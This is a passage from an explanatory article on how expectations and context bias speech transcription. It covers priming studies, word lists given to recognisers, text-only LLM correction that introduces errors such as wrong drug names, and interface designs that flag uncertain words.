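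The suggestion also affected other parts of the recording. In the section before the supposed bank account, only 2 of 76 people wrote "bank" at first, but 11 of the 30 did after seeing the phrase.

In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) used an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Years after the call, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong, and the court kept the passage from the jury, which acquitted the caller.

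None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the phrase unprompted, but about half accepted it once the researchers suggested it, most of them with confidence. Nineteen heard no words at first, but only seven still heard none after a first suggestion, which was either this phrase or "I can't breathe". *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* reports an earlier experiment with 190 people that used the same call. According to Fraser and Kinoshita, many participants in that experiment still heard the phrase after learning of evidence against it, and the phrase influenced their verdicts.

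Fraser and Kinoshita also describe a "circularity of reasoning" that closely resembles double counting. Investigators hear certain words because of what they already believe about a case. They put those words in a transcript, which other people then treat as evidence for the same belief.

These recordings were exceptionally unclear, and the phrases were proposed by people, not recognisers. Still, the made-up phrase fitted the sound better than the police phrase, and far more listeners accepted it. A recogniser's guess usually fits both the sound and the context, so it could be especially persuasive. Someone checking a doubtful word should therefore listen to the recording before reading the transcript.

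### Telling a recogniser what to expect

Many transcription services let users supply a list of names or technical terms, or a prompt describing the recording. This makes the recogniser more strongly expect words that its general training covers badly. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared two ways of adding word lists to Whisper large-v2 against three audio language models that take the list in a prompt. The table gives error rates for rare words in YouTube recordings.

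| Recogniser | No list | Only words that were spoken | Spoken words plus 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, list read through attention | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, list added to vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

Adding the words from an accurate list to Whisper's vocabulary removed 88 per cent of these errors. Users rarely know in advance which words a speaker will say, so the last column is closer to ordinary use. There, the audio language models lost much of their gain, while both versions of Whisper kept nearly all of theirs.

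The vocabulary method did worse when the list contained 250 words and the speaker used none of them. On earnings calls, its error rate rose from 18.7 to 29.0 per cent for rare words and from 12.7 to 13.9 per cent for all other words. Huber and Waibel found that most of the additional errors were insertions.

*Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 15-second clips of earnings calls. Word lists improved the recognition of names in every system, but listed names that were not in the clip caused false insertions. A list with the company name "Sify" made Whisper large-v3-turbo write the name more than a dozen times in a row, and another list made OpenAI's online service transcribe an English speaker in Swedish.

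A less obvious error occurred when a speaker said good morning to Johan. Without a list, one system wrote "Yoran", which a reader could recognise as a mishearing. With a list that included both Johan and Julien, it wrote "Julien", which was plausible because another person on the call had that name.

The gains can also be too small to affect overall accuracy. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) used GPT-4o Transcribe on 10.6 hours of interviews from Alaska, recorded on cassette in the 1970s and 1980s. They compared transcripts made without a prompt to transcripts made with one that gave the speakers' names, a short biography and a list of local terms. The median change in word error rate with the prompt was +0.6 percentage points (interval −1.1 to +1.0), so they could not detect an effect.

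The prompt increased correct occurrences of the listed terms by 75, judged by comparing counts with the reference transcript, but it also increased surplus occurrences from 18 to 48. That is two extra false names for every five extra correct ones, which may be a good trade for someone searching an archive but a poor one for someone quoting it.

A system can also take candidate words from context and check them against the sound. Huber and Waibel asked Qwen3-Omni whether each word on a context list was in the recording, and removed those it rejected. This filter kept 94 to 99 per cent of the listed words that speakers had said. With 250 extra words on the original list, filtering lowered VibeVoice-ASR's rare-word error rate from 9.9 to 3.7 per cent on clean audiobooks and from 16.4 to 12.1 per cent on earnings calls. The filter was less selective on the calls, where it let through about two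 absent words for every spoken one.

Other researchers have built separate tools for this check. *VISH-ASR* (2026) searches the output of a CTC recogniser for each listed word before writing the prompt. *CLAR* (2026) uses a trained retrieval model and cut the error rate on listed words in Mandarin recordings from 12.9 to 2.8 per cent, though wrongly retrieved words occasionally disrupted the rest of the transcript.

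A word list can also cause double counting. A recogniser given a patient's medication list will probably spell "Cetraben" correctly more often. But a doctor who then finds Cetraben in both the transcript and the list shouldn't treat them as independent sources, because the list helped to produce the transcript.

### Correcting a transcript without the audio

Some services pass the finished transcript to a language model for correction. If the model receives only text, it can apply its expectations but can't check them against the sound. Suppose that a clearer recording of the dose favours "fifty" by 20 to 1. After applying the usual 9 to 1 expectation of "fifteen", the recogniser still favours "fifty" by 20 to 9 and writes it. If a language model then applies the same expectation again, the odds of "fifty" fall to 20 to 81, and the model changes the correct dose to "fifteen".

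In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes happen. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts and those of a separate recogniser, with and without the recording. The table shows how often it introduced an error into a correct transcript.

| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with audio | Other recogniser's, text only | Other recogniser's, with audio |
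|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Some of these errors are only differences in spelling, such as "postoperative" and "post operative", but others change the meaning. Without the audio, Gemini changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". It also replaced "oxyconosol", a misspelling of the antifungal drug oxiconazole, with "oxycontin", an opioid. With the audio, it kept "loss of hair" and corrected the drug name.

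The average error rate did not reveal this damage. On medical dictation, correcting the separate recogniser's transcripts from the text alone left the word error rate almost unchanged, at about 16.1 per cent, because the repairs offset the new errors. Correction that also used the audio lowered the rate to about 14.5 per cent.

General knowledge sometimes helped where the audio did not. Gemini corrected "forxa" to the diabetes drug "forxiga" when it had only the text, but not when it had the recording. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) gives mixed examples from medical lectures. Its correction stage changed "Annihilation" back to "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax, but it also added ibuprofen to a discussion that never mentioned it and changed preventing hypokalemia (low potassium) to preventing hyperkalemia (high potassium).

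Access to the audio doesn't always keep a model from making transcripts worse. Even with the recording, GPT Audio made them worse by more than eight percentage points on two of the three collections. Voxtral rarely edited its own transcripts from text alone, and having the audio did not consistently reduce the harm from its edits. Kudryavtsev and colleagues also gave the models different instructions with and without audio, so the audio may not explain the whole difference in Gemini's results.

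Language models correct transcripts better when they receive several candidates instead of one. Kudryavtsev and colleagues cite gains for models trained to work from such lists, whereas models without this training that were given a single transcript mostly made it worse. The candidates probably help by giving the model some indication of which words fit the audio.

### Gaps, marks, alternatives and links

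If the recording doesn't settle a word, software can do more than write its best guess as ordinary text. The main options for the uncertain dose are:

| Output | What the reader gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| "(unclear) milligrams" | Uses their own expectation only once | Loses a guess that is right nine times in ten |
| "fifteen (inferred) milligrams" | Sees the guess and a warning | Doesn't know what else fits the sound |
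| "fifteen or fifty milligrams" | Sees which words fit the sound | Has to choose |
| "fifteen milligrams", linked to the audio | Can hear the evidence | Needs time and the recording |

Whether context should decide a word depends on how people will use the transcript. Someone following live captions needs a readable sentence immediately, and a guess that is right nine times in ten is much better than a gap. A pharmacist reading a dose needs to know if it could instead be 50 milligrams, so the transcript should show both numbers and give access to the recording. These additions aren't worthwhile for an ordinary "the".

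Sailor and colleagues found that many words depend only weakly on their own stretch of sound. Marking every inferred word would therefore make most transcripts unpleasant to read, and there is some evidence that people ignore marks when there are so many.

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 people to correct German transcripts as the recordings played. Participants removed 47 per cent of the errors when no words were underlined, 48 per cent when the software underlined about 4 per cent of the words, and 45 per cent when it underlined 13 to 21 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant.

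The marks influenced which words people changed only when there were few marks. With light marking, the odds of a participant editing an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. With heavy marking, the difference was not significant. Seven participants said they had started to ignore the marks, and ten found them irritating.

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) also found that underlining low-confidence words did not make people faster or more accurate overall at finding errors. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that such marks can draw attention away from errors as well as towards them.

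Inaccurate marks may be part of the reason. Across nine recognisers, Kuhn and colleagues found that only about half of the words flagged by confidence scores were wrong, and that the flags missed about half of the errors. Participants also could not replay the audio, so when a mark made them doubt a word, they could not check it. The results are good evidence against heavy marking based on confidence scores. They are weaker evidence against marking only a few doses, names and negations that cannot be determined from the audio, with a link from each to the recording.

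A warning can be audible. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), participants listened to a synthetic voice reading transcripts aloud. When the voice slowed down only where the recogniser's confidence was low, they detected 12 per cent more errors than when it read everything slowly, and took 11 per cent less time.

Alternatives are most useful if the list is short. Harwath, Gruenstein and McGraw trained a model to predict which alternatives would help a user correct a word, and shortened the lists without reducing the number of words that users could correct. When the software has inferred a word from context, it should choose alternatives that fit the sound, even if context makes them unlikely. A list ranked by overall probability might leave out "fifty" because the context that led the recogniser to write "fifteen" also makes "fifty"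 unlikely.

Even when listeners see two options, the one they see first can still influence what they hear. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, 84 per cent of listeners accepted the more plausible "I can't breathe" when it was suggested first, but only 68 per cent did so after seeing the inaccurate phrase. An interface for checking important words could therefore play the clip before showing any text.

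If a hospital deletes its recordings, the transcription software would first have to measure how well the audio supports each important word and save the alternatives.
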